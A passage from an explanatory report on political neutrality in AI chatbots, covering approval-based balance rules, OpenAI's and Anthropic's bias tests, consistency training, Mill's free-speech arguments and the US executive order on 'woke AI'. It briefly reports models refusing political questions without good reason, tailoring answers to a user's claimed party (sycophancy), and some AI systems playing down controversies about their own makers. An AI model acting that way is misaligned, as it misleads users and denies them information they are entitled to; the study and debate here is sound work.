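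The balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Each side rated them only 0.06 below answers written from its own perspective. Grok resembles answer C in the example above, because the two sides rated it almost equally but both preferred the balanced answers. A company that looked only at the gap between the sides would have thought Grok nearly perfect.

Some cases are harder than the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side's case as well as their own. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "there are not two sides of this coin". All the ratings come from Americans, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

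Another weakness of the rule, which a survey like this can't reveal, is that it rewards a side for becoming harder to please. If we add an answer D to the tax cut example, and 45% of supporters and 65% of opponents approve of it, B still wins. But if the opponents become stricter and their approval of every answer drops by 20 points, B is approved by 55% of supporters and 35% of opponents, while D is approved by 45% of each, so D wins. The opponents get a more favourable answer although neither their arguments nor the facts have changed.

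### When one side is wrong on the facts

Maximum equal approval can also favour a false answer. Suppose official figures show that tax revenue fell in the year after the cut, but many supporters believe that it rose. An answer that reports the fall gets approval from 90% of opponents and 35% of supporters. The false answer that experts disagree about whether revenue fell gets 50% from each group. Both answers are on the frontier, but only the second has equal approval, so the rule selects it.

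Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about values, such as whether people favoured carbon taxes, instead of facts, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect the need to satisfy both sides to encourage accuracy on factual disputes, but they haven't tested this. It might work where each side would catch the errors that hurt it. In the tax example, though, the vague answer is popular because it leaves out a fact that one side doesn't want to hear.

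Presenting a weak claim as the equal of a well-supported one is known as false balance, or "both-sidesism". The problem is older than chatbots. From 1949, the US Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to the newsletter essay *AI's Political Architecture*, critics of neutrality worried about false equivalence and airtime for fringe views, and many people believe the doctrine led stations to avoid controversy. A chatbot that must always present a second side could likewise give weak claims too much weight or avoid controversial topics.

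Wikipedia's neutrality policy gives each view space in proportion to its significance. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two encyclopedias, turns that policy into a checklist. Under this checklist, a neutral article should present significant views fairly and proportionally, separate facts from opinions, and avoid exaggerating fringe views or stating seriously contested claims as facts.

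A similar fix would work for maximum equal approval. A developer could first discard inaccurate answers and then look for the highest equal approval among the rest. A chatbot would then say that revenue fell and present both sides of the argument about whether lower taxes were worth it. But someone would have to decide which answers are inaccurate, which is easy for last year's revenue and much harder for a forecast of growth over the next decade.

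Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Under that rule, a chatbot can report a fact that embarrasses one party without having to find an equally embarrassing one about the other.

### OpenAI's test

Companies can't survey thousands of people about every new model, so they use AI graders. In October 2025, OpenAI published the results of a test with about 500 questions. The test has five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. The charged questions on immigration include one about why the US is funding "racist border militarization" and another that describes the country as "being invaded".

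GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

- **User invalidation:** the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint in political terms, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** the answer repeats and amplifies the slant of the question.
- **Personal political expression:** the model presents a political opinion as its own.
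- **Asymmetric coverage:** the answer emphasises one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one.
- **Political refusal:** the model declines a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as a bias, whereas Fisher and colleagues list refusal as a way to approximate neutrality, so the same refusal could be judged biased under one approach and approximately neutral under the other.

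Each answer gets a bias score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, averaged 0.107 and 0.138. The GPT-5 models' average scores were about 30% lower than their predecessors', which doesn't necessarily mean 30% fewer biased answers. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of good behaviour score above zero, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced more.

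OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The percentage is low partly because it includes responses that have nothing to do with politics, such as pasta recipes, which make up most of the total and count as unbiased.

Suppose 2% of responses were political. Out of a million responses, 20,000 would be political and up to 100 would show bias. That is 0.01% of all responses but 0.5% of the political ones, or one in 200:

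0.01% / 2% = 0.5%

If the share were 3.9%, as Zu found in public chatbot conversations, the figure would be about 0.26%, or one in 390. Both rates are low, but 26 to 50 times the rate OpenAI highlighted. The company did not give a separate figure for political responses in its announcement.

The test also leaves out answers that use web search, and the detailed results cover only US English. OpenAI says early results suggest the same kinds of bias occur in other regions. On its page about the 2026 elections, last updated in October, OpenAI mentions the test but gives no new scores.

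### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic measures even-handedness, which means giving opposing political requests equally helpful and well-supported answers. A researcher might ask a model for a persuasive essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and then for one supporting the Republicans'. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.

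The November 2025 version has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for essays, analyses and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. It also recorded how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused.

Anthropic published the test, so other researchers can run it too. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it on several newer models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. Anthropic has published further scores for its own models in its April 2026 election update and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are two versions of the same model with different safeguards.

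| Tested by | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| | Grok 4 | 96% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| | GPT-5 | 89% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| Phan and colleagues, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 90% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% |
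| | Grok 4.3 | 53% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.3% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 94.9% |

Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 mainly by responding more evenly to requests for funny stories that argue for a political position and requests to convince the user of one. It also refused less often, in 2.1% of cases compared with 5.1%. Both results are for the model without a system prompt.

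Anthropic designed and graded the test, which is a conflict of interest, although two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude in the first round. To check the grading, the company had other models grade some of the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other on only 85%.

Those agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. The six models in the first round had an average pass rate of about 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Claude and GPT-5 did clearly better, but they still disagreed on 8% of pairs, compared with the 18% expected by chance.

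GPT-5's and Claude's grades differed most for Llama 4. According to an Anthropic appendix on a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, such as an answer saying only that the issue was complex and people disagreed, while Claude marked those pairs as failures. Part of Llama 4's low score therefore depends on whether a polite answer with no substance counts as even-handed.

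*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) used a similar test on 11 models in 16 languages and found that the choice of grader can matter a lot, with three AI graders passing between 85.9% and 97.2% of the same pairs. Most of the differences in the table above are smaller than that 11.3-point gap, so rows from different testers aren't a reliable ranking. Grok's drop from 96% to 53% is too large to dismiss on that basis. But Anthropic tested an earlier version of Grok and included xAI's system prompt, so the two figures don't show that the model itself changed that much.

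The three graders did agree on which topics had problems. The main grader rated 14.5% of all pairs as uneven, but between 25% and 40% of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change. On those topics, all 11 models were uneven in the same direction. An average over 150 topics can therefore hide a consistent slant on the few that matter most in an election, and switching to another company's model may not avoid it.

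Where a model's neutral text falls between two sides of a debate also depends on the language of the request. Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write the case for a policy, the case against it and neutral passages, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two cases. Factors involving language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as factors involving the choice of model. But 88% of all the variation was between passages on the same topic, by the same model and in the same language. Most of this came from how the researchers had worded the request, so a single answer is poor evidence of whether a model is neutral.

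### Passing the test and still leaning

A model can treat opposing requests equally and still favour one side when it has to choose, just as a speechwriter could write equally good speeches for both parties and still vote for one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 94% on Anthropic's test, but it was one of the six models whose survey answers leaned towards the Democrats in Törnberg and Schimmel's study.

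This kind of lean may come from the test format, as Tam argues, because multiple-choice questions rule out a balanced reply. That is a fair criticism of using such tests to predict everyday answers. But users can also force a choice, as the Brookings researchers did with their reminders, and a voter who insists on a one-word answer will get one that reflects whatever preference the model still has.

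Models can also pass Anthropic's test while using different rhetoric for the two sides. Phan and colleagues compare answers about counterparts such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. They measure whether the model gives substantive help with both (helpfulness consistency) and whether it uses similar framing, caveats and moral language (sentiment consistency). In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack" on Islam, and offered to criticise specific doctrines and movements instead.

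GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's test but only 38% on sentiment consistency, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and 40.5%. These percentages are averages of three-level ratings, so 38% doesn't mean that 38% of the pairs were balanced. Some of the measured asymmetry may also be justified, and a test that treats every difference as bias risks rewarding false balance. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so accurate critiques of them needn't have the same tone or number of caveats.

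### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues then tried to train the asymmetry out of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, using about 1,000 prompts. For half of the prompts, an AI judge rewarded helpful answers. For the other half, the judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic, and gave the highest marks to answers midway between the two.

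Either reward alone would have encouraged a shortcut. A model that gets credit only for balance can hedge every answer or refuse. A model that gets credit only for helpfulness can argue for whatever the user wants, with no concern for balance. So on the second set of prompts, the researchers multiplied two scores:

reward = balance × helpfulness

An evasive answer might score 1 for balance, but if it scores 0 for helpfulness, its reward is 1 × 0 = 0.

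| Measure | Before training | After training | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

A small model thus outperformed much larger ones on all three measures. Its result on Anthropic's test is especially useful because the researchers hadn't trained it on prompts of that kind. They also used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge during training but GPT-5.5 for the final scores, so the model hadn't simply learned to produce answers that the final grader scored highly.

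Instructions alone did much less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much. The models seem to have become more balanced partly by becoming less useful.

The training made the model's choices between US policy proposals somewhat more centrist, although they stayed within roughly the same range as before. This isn't a failure, because the aim was to make the model treat the two sides consistently. But training for even-handedness may therefore leave much of a model's lean in forced choices intact.

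An AI model also wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning examples that defined the midpoint. If its right-leaning examples were more extreme than its left-leaning ones, the "balanced" midpoint would be too far to the right, and the trained model would learn to treat that slant as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked the examples for this problem but haven't tried examples that people wrote and labelled. The final test covered 50 pairs of topics from US and other Western politics. It used only single answers, so it can't show whether the balance would last through a long conversation.

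Even with perfect examples, the midpoint between left and right isn't necessarily what most people want. On an issue where 80% of the public agrees with one side, a model trained towards the midpoint would give answers far from the majority view. Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could aim instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who study an issue before making recommendations. The model would then favour the considered opinion of a representative public instead of being neutral between left and right.

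## Should answers that depart from favoured positions be permitted?

A government, a majority, an expert body or a developer may want to stop a chatbot from giving an answer they dislike. Whether any of them should have the power to do so is a moral question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* distinguishes from the question of what the law allows. Permitting an answer means that nobody forces the company to withhold it, not that anyone endorses it. The company may still choose to withhold it.

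A ban on unfavoured answers would forbid many answers to ordinary political questions. When eight models voted on Swiss referendums in Barmettler's study, they agreed with the government's recommendation 48% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. A rule against contradicting the government would have forbidden between 11% and 52% of a model's votes. The models sided with the majority of voters 60% to 98% of the time, so a rule against contradicting the majority would have forbidden between 2% and 40%. The whole electorate was deciding these yes-or-no questions, and large parties disagreed on many of them.

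### Arguments for permission

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason for permitting dissent in *On Liberty* (1859): the authority may be wrong. He argued that no government, majority or expert is infallible, and that people correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. If an authority forbids an objection, people lose a way of finding out whether it was right.

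Mill considered the objection that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they may ban harmful opinions on the same basis. He answered that acting on a belief that critics have had every chance to refute is different from assuming the belief is true in order to stop them from refuting it. A finance ministry can cut taxes because it trusts its own forecast, but if it also stops chatbots from disputing that forecast, it is less likely to discover an error. Mill also rejected defending a ban on the grounds that the official view is useful, because people can be wrong about its usefulness too.

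Mill's argument survives even though a chatbot may not be the kind of critic he had in mind. Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill’s On Liberty Obsolete?*, points out that Mill gave absolute protection only to "thought and discussion", meaning reasoned exchange on matters of general interest, and not to all communication. Mill also wanted people to hear arguments "from persons who actually believe them", and a chatbot that will argue either side on request hardly fits that description. But he added that if an important truth has no real opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. A chatbot can supply such arguments.

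Others doubt that open discussion favours the truth. The literary theorist Stanley Fish, whom the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *John Stuart Mill* lists among Mill's critics, denies that a marketplace of ideas exists outside the academic seminar. The persuasion experiments give him some support, since false claims seemed to persuade people as well as true ones. But Mill's argument can hold even if truth loses some debates, because it requires only that a mistaken policy is likely to last longer when nobody is allowed to criticise it.

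Another argument for permitting these answers is that the adults who ask have a right to make up their own minds, and need relevant facts and arguments to do so. Mill thought that silencing an opinion robs "those who dissent from the opinion, still more than those who hold it". This argument applies to chatbots whether or not a machine has a right to speak. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a refusal that keeps members of a minority group from learning their rights.

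Users can look elsewhere, though this is less practical if the same rule covers every chatbot and search summary. They also arguably have no right to a machine's verdict, and a voter who gets both candidates' records and the main arguments loses little if the chatbot won't say whom to vote for. The argument therefore supports allowing chatbots to give facts and arguments much more strongly than it supports allowing them to say "vote for this party", especially since chatbots have matched voters with parties so badly.

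A third reason to permit these answers is that governments change. If one government acquires the power to forbid answers, the next will inherit it and may have very different views on which answers are harmful. FIRE, a US free speech organisation, argues in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that free expression shouldn't depend on "the party in power". Mill went further and said even the best government has no right to this power.

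Governments also inherit the powers to tax and to police, and democracies manage the risk of misuse through courts and narrowly written laws rather than by abolishing taxes. But a government that controls political answers can influence how voters judge its record, and so whether it loses the next election. The risk that a later government will misuse the power is a strong argument against letting governments forbid "biased" or "harmful" answers, because each new government can reinterpret those words. It is a much weaker argument against requiring chatbots to give the correct polling date, which leaves little to reinterpret.

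Finally, suppressing an accurate answer can mislead. Suppose tax revenue fell after a tax cut, and a rule stops a chatbot from reporting the fall. A user who asks about the effects of the cut and hears only about growth will probably conclude that there was no bad news. Companies also have a motive to suppress accurate answers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them.

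An open refusal is less misleading, because a user who reads "I can't discuss this" at least knows that something is missing. This argument therefore rules out false answers and silent omissions, but not every refusal.

### Arguments for limits

A newspaper's slant reaches its own readers, but if the handful of models that answer questions from many millions of people share a slant, users will encounter it whichever model they ask. Barmettler compared the questionnaire answers of 19 leading models from different model families and found that any two agreed 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for Swiss politicians from the same party. The models were less alike on the referendums, but the questionnaire result suggests that switching chatbots may not give a user a different political view.

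Popular models reach many people, which is a good reason to test them and to encourage variety among them, but not to impose a favoured position. The imposed position would reach just as many people, and a rule that bound every company would make the models even more alike, so if the position turned out to be wrong, the same mistake would appear in all of them.

A second argument for limits is that no author answers for what a chatbot writes. A columnist who distorts the facts can lose readers or a job. Blasi notes that Mill relied on this kind of pressure and wanted the public to condemn dishonest or malicious advocacy whichever side it came from. Readers can't shame a chatbot, and nobody at the company that made it chose its particular words.

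FIRE treats the engineers who build a chatbot and the users who prompt it as the speakers, comparing them with writers and directors. The comparison is a stretch for an individual answer, because a director has usually seen the film before its release, while neither engineers nor users have usually seen the answer before the chatbot gives it. But the company decides how to train and test the model, so it can reasonably be held responsible for systematic faults. That responsibility doesn't justify a ban on dissenting answers, because answers that follow the government line have no author either.

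Hidden slant is a more serious problem, because users can't allow for a slant they don't know about. Some users do notice. According to Harrison (2025), a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. But people judging answers for slant are probably more alert to it than someone who just wants to know what a minimum wage does.

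The natural remedy for a hidden slant is disclosure, although users who know about a slant can still be influenced by it. A company that advertises neutrality and knowingly sells a slanted product has also deceived its customers. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots, as PYMNTS reported in *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The argument from hidden slant still holds, but it applies equally to slants that the government likes.

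Elections make mistakes harder to correct. Mill's case for free discussion depends on someone having time to answer a bad argument, and a voter who gets a false answer on the morning of the election may vote before anyone corrects it. Mill himself thought that circumstances matter. He would have let the press print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but allowed punishment for saying the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

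Most chatbot answers are much closer to a newspaper article than to a speech before a mob. Voters most need to hear criticism of the government in the weeks before an election, so a ban on unfavoured answers during the campaign would help whoever is in office. Protecting elections justifies rules on answers about polling dates and voter eligibility, and perhaps on unreliable party matching, but not a ban on saying that a government's policy has failed.

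The last argument for limits is that customers can choose what they buy. A ministry that wants an assistant to explain its benefit rules needn't pay for one that argues against them, and few people would call that censorship. The argument is sound if the contract covers only the version the ministry's own staff use, but a large customer can also influence the version everyone else gets. Brookings criticises political pressure to build conservative values into chatbots in the name of neutrality. A useful test is whether the company can sell a different version to other people without losing the contract.

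### Must an aligned model lean left?

Most of these arguments treat a political slant as a problem to reduce or at least disclose. Hagendorff disagrees. He argues that a left lean is a predictable result of aligning a model, which means training it to behave according to chosen values. His argument has five steps:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Honest models follow the best evidence, including on climate change and vaccines, where rejection of expert views is more common on the far right.
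3. Harmless models avoid hate speech, exclusion and discrimination, which are central concerns of progressive politics.
4. Developers don't train models to honour values that conservatives emphasise more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
5. Aligned models will therefore lean left, and developers who try to remove the lean will make them less truthful or give more weight to views that can cause harm.

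Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but several studies bear on his premises.

The argument about honesty is partly right. If one party denies an established fact more often than its rival, an honest chatbot will contradict that party more often, and contradicting both equally would mean misleading people. But this applies only to questions that evidence can settle, so it covers rejecting climate science, which is a factual mistake, but not preferring lower taxes.

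Hagendorff supports this step with Fulay and colleagues' finding that training on true and false statements usually produced a left lean. He suggests the cause is probably scientific consensus on issues such as climate and public health. The results for individual topics don't fit that explanation well. On climate change, the truth-trained models scored left-leaning statements 0.066 points higher than right-leaning ones. On labour unions, where there is no comparable scientific consensus, the gap was 0.232 points. On the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored 0.151 points higher. The models were small, and the researchers had removed the climate examples they found from the training data, so the comparison isn't decisive.

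Models also lean left when they make things up. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models questions about news articles and used a classifier to label the politics of the sentences they invented. Even for right-leaning articles, 60% to 66% of the inventions labelled left or right were labelled left. The classifier may have made mistakes, but honesty can't explain a slant in invented material, so removing that part of the lean would make a model more honest.

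The step about harm depends on a contested view of what counts as harm. Someone who thinks a foetus has a right to life sees abortion as a grave harm, while someone who doesn't may see a ban on abortion as the harm. Both want to prevent harm, so a model can't determine which of them is right from an instruction to be harmless. Gun control raises the same problem, because one side fears shootings and the other fears leaving people unable to defend themselves.

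*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, found that developers take harmlessness to include promoting politeness and representation and preventing bias and offensive content. It compares this aim with Mill's principle that society may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, but notes that developers also try to prevent users from harming themselves. Mill explicitly rejected that as a reason for compulsion. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites criticism that alignment work oversimplifies harm and applies the idea vaguely and inconsistently.

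Hagendorff acknowledges that the idea of harm depends on values, and that a right-wing version of alignment might emphasise community, authority and sacredness. This weakens the claim of "inevitability" in his title, because developers could choose differently. Anthropic, for example, has rewarded Claude for respecting traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. Hagendorff's argument is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why many current models lean left than as proof that every honest and harmless model must.

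A commitment to honesty and harmlessness can't by itself explain why a model's political leaning varies. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested gave mostly Republican-leaning survey answers when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. In Barmettler's study, models that sided with left-wing parties on a questionnaire were closer to the centre on referendums. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were most left-libertarian in English and more centrist or right-leaning in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. Each model had the same training throughout these comparisons.

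Hagendorff could answer that flattering a conservative is dishonest, and that alignment training may work less well in Turkish than in English. On that view, a perfectly aligned model would lean left for everyone. This position is coherent, but it describes a model that doesn't exist yet, and holding it means giving up the claim that alignment explains the answers people get now.

Developers can also reduce a slant without making a model deny facts. According to Harrison, Hall and his co-authors found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and that more users trusted the results. In Stray and colleagues' survey, liberals and conservatives both gave high marks to answers with a short paragraph for each side. Neither result shows that the models stayed equally harmless, so neutrality and harmlessness could still conflict on some subjects. But when asked whether to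 adopt a carbon tax, for example, a model can accept climate science and still explain why people disagree about the tax.

### Four disputed answers

The distinctions between truth, values and disclosure help to show who has a reasonable complaint about a particular answer.

Suppose a government denies that human activity is warming the climate, and a chatbot tells a user that it is. This is a dispute about a settled fact, and the evidence supports the chatbot. The government can publish its own evidence and ask for a correction if the chatbot gets a figure wrong, but it can't reasonably demand that the chatbot deny the warming. If the company gave in, its users would have a stronger complaint than the government's, because the chatbot would be answering a factual question with a political position.

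Mill's argument doesn't require the chatbot to present both sides as equally likely. He thought that in mathematics there is nothing to say for the wrong side, but that in natural science people don't understand the right answer until they know why the alternatives fail. A good reply would therefore explain why changes in the sun, for example, don't account for recent warming. If the user then asks whether to tax carbon, that question also involves values, and the government's view deserves a fair hearing.

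Suppose most people in a country support assisted dying, and a chatbot tells a user that the practice is wrong. Most people there may dislike the answer, but majority opinion doesn't settle a moral question. A user has a better complaint if they wanted arguments and got a verdict, or if they bought the chatbot because the company promised balance. Those complaints concern disclosure and broken promises, and they would be just as strong if the chatbot had endorsed assisted dying.

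A company has a good commercial reason to avoid verdicts on political questions. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay on research with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, reports that Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers most, and preferred answers slanted towards their own side to answers slanted towards the other. This supports balance as a default, but it doesn't show that the law should forbid, for example, a religious organisation from offering a chatbot that openly teaches its own view.

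Suppose a finance ministry forecasts that a tax cut will pay for itself, and a chatbot answers that it will probably widen the deficit. This is a factual dispute that nobody can settle yet. The ministry can reasonably object if the chatbot misreports or omits its forecast, or treats a disputed prediction as certain, but not just because the chatbot favours other economists' forecasts.

One result won't show who forecasts better. If the chatbot gives a 70% chance of a wider deficit and the deficit narrows, it may still have judged the odds correctly. Over many forecasts, about 70 of every 100 events it rates 70% likely should happen. If its misses mostly favour one side's economic theory, critics have evidence of a slant. Lee and colleagues looked for this kind of pattern in published research findings. Until the results are in, the chatbot should name the assumptions behind its forecast,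 such as expected growth, so that users can see where the ministry disagrees.

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' responses to a request to rank the last five US presidents on antisemitism. His office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* says ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Donald Trump last. Bailey said this contradicted "objective historical facts", citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states. He suggested the companies might have deceived consumers by advertising their chatbots as neutral.

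The embassy move and the accords are facts, but a ranking also depends on how much they count compared with, for example, a president's response to antisemitism at home. Suppose President A scores 9 out of 10 on policy towards Israel and 3 on the domestic response, while President B scores 5 and 6. If policy towards Israel has a weight of *w* and the domestic response has the remaining weight, the totals are:

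A = 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*

B = 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − *w*

President A comes first if *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%, and President B comes first if it is below. Two people can therefore agree on every score and still disagree about the ranking. Assigning the scores would also require judgement.

The dispute is mainly over values and disclosure. A user can reasonably object if the chatbot doesn't explain its criteria, and Trump can object to any false statement about his record. Bailey would have a case if a company had promised neutrality while deliberately training its chatbot to treat the parties differently, and he asked about that in his letters. But a low ranking isn't evidence of such training. FIRE accuses him of using consumer protection law to turn political speech into grounds for a fraud investigation. It also points out that he represented Missouri in a lawsuit accusing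 the Biden administration of pressuring social media companies to remove posts.

The timing of Bailey's complaint shows how hard it would be for companies to satisfy everyone. In *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the technology newsletter Platformer contrasts the complaint with a congressional campaign over claims that technology companies disadvantage right-wing views. It calls the two demands logically opposite, because Bailey was in effect complaining that the companies hadn't censored their models enough.

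### Positions a reader could hold

Some readers will conclude that companies should be free to offer any political answers they like, and that users should be free to choose among them. These readers would have to accept openly partisan chatbots such as Gab's Arya, and owners who change answers they dislike, as Musk did with Grok. They would also have to rely on competition to correct political slant, even though many models currently lean the same way.

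Others will want the state to regulate disclosure but not viewpoints. Companies could take sides, but they would have to publish test results and keep their promises about neutrality. People who hold this view have to accept that a disclosed slant may still win votes, and they have to apply the rules just as firmly to a slant they share. They also need to say who would run the tests, since a regulator that defines bias gains some influence over the answers.

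A third position is that general-purpose chatbots should report settled facts plainly and present several sides on questions of value. Anyone who holds it has to decide which facts are settled and which views deserve space. Users who want a blunt opinion can switch to another chatbot if this is only one company's policy. If it is a law, its supporters need to address the worry that the next government could change those decisions.

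Readers who agree with Hagendorff can accept that making a chatbot safe also makes it lean left. They should then be willing to defend the interpretation of harm that produces this lean, and to tell conservative users that the chatbot uses it. They also can't value honesty only when it helps the left. If the evidence on a tax or a regulation supports the conservative side, the chatbot has to say so.

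Another possible view is that chatbots shouldn't recommend parties or candidates until they can do it reliably. To be consistent, they would then have to refuse to recommend the governing party as well as its opponents, while still answering questions about their records. They would also have to turn away voters who supply their own criteria and want help applying them.

Finally, someone could hold that a government or a majority may forbid answers that depart from its position. They must then say which authority prevails when the government, the public and the experts disagree. They must also accept that a government they oppose would have the same power, and that when the authority is wrong about a fact, the chatbot will repeat the mistake to everyone who asks.

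## What has the United States government asked of AI companies?

The federal government has told AI companies that the models they sell to federal agencies must be truthful and politically neutral. It has also proposed treating a hidden political slant in any commercial chatbot as a deceptive trade practice. Under both measures, officials judge whether a company has slanted its model, and a company may change its answers to stay out of trouble even though neither measure lists forbidden answers.

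### Executive Order 14319

The conditions for sellers come from Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Agencies may buy only large language models that meet two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
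- Ideological neutrality: the model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The administration argues that Americans of all ages will learn from AI, and that built-in social agendas make it less accurate. The order gives three examples. One model, evidently Gemini, changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third answered that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. None of these examples involves a party, an election or an economic policy. The order doesn't cite tests that place most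 models left of centre, which would have been more relevant evidence.

The exception for prompted or visible judgements makes this part of the neutrality principle closer, in practice, to a disclosure rule than its name suggests. If a civil servant asks for a speech in favour of a tax cut, the model can write a one-sided speech, because the user prompted the judgement. If the developer has told the model to favour tax cuts in every answer, the exception seems to apply as long as users can easily read that instruction, but a secret instruction would break the rule. Vendors can show that they are open about such judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results.

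The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further. An unintended lean that comes from political writing on the web wouldn't breach the developer's duty. It might still breach the general requirement that models be neutral, which has no exception for accidents. The order doesn't define "neutral", so an agency has to choose among conflicting definitions.

The order's examples are also one-sided. It lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as concepts that DEI brings into AI, and it names no right-wing dogma. Researchers and voters disagree, for instance, about whether systemic racism explains a gap in pay. A model that set out the evidence on both sides should satisfy the order's general wording, but a cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the subject.

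### What vendors have to document

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, 120 days to write instructions for agencies. Its director issued them on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, as memorandum M-26-04. Under the instructions from Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, agencies must request four things when they seek to buy a language model:

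- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

An agency can ask for more if it needs to, for example because the public will use the chatbot. It can request the system prompt, a description of what the filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask about changes made to comply with regulations from outside the US federal government, which would include those of the European Union, China, and American states.

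Agencies should avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, though this is not an absolute ban. A purchasing officer would also learn little about a model's politics from its weights, but might learn a lot from the system prompt and test results.

By 11 March 2026, agencies had to update their purchasing rules and give their staff a way to report violations. Contracts must make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment. If a vendor refuses to fix a problem and the agency ends the contract, the executive order requires the vendor to pay for removing the system. Vought's memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

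The memo sets no pass mark for neutrality. As an example of a bias test, it mentions pairs of prompts on political topics, which Anthropic's even-handedness test also uses. Vendors can choose which test to report, and that choice could decide whether a model looks neutral. GPT-5.5, for example, did far better on Anthropic's test than on Phan and colleagues' measure of balanced tone.

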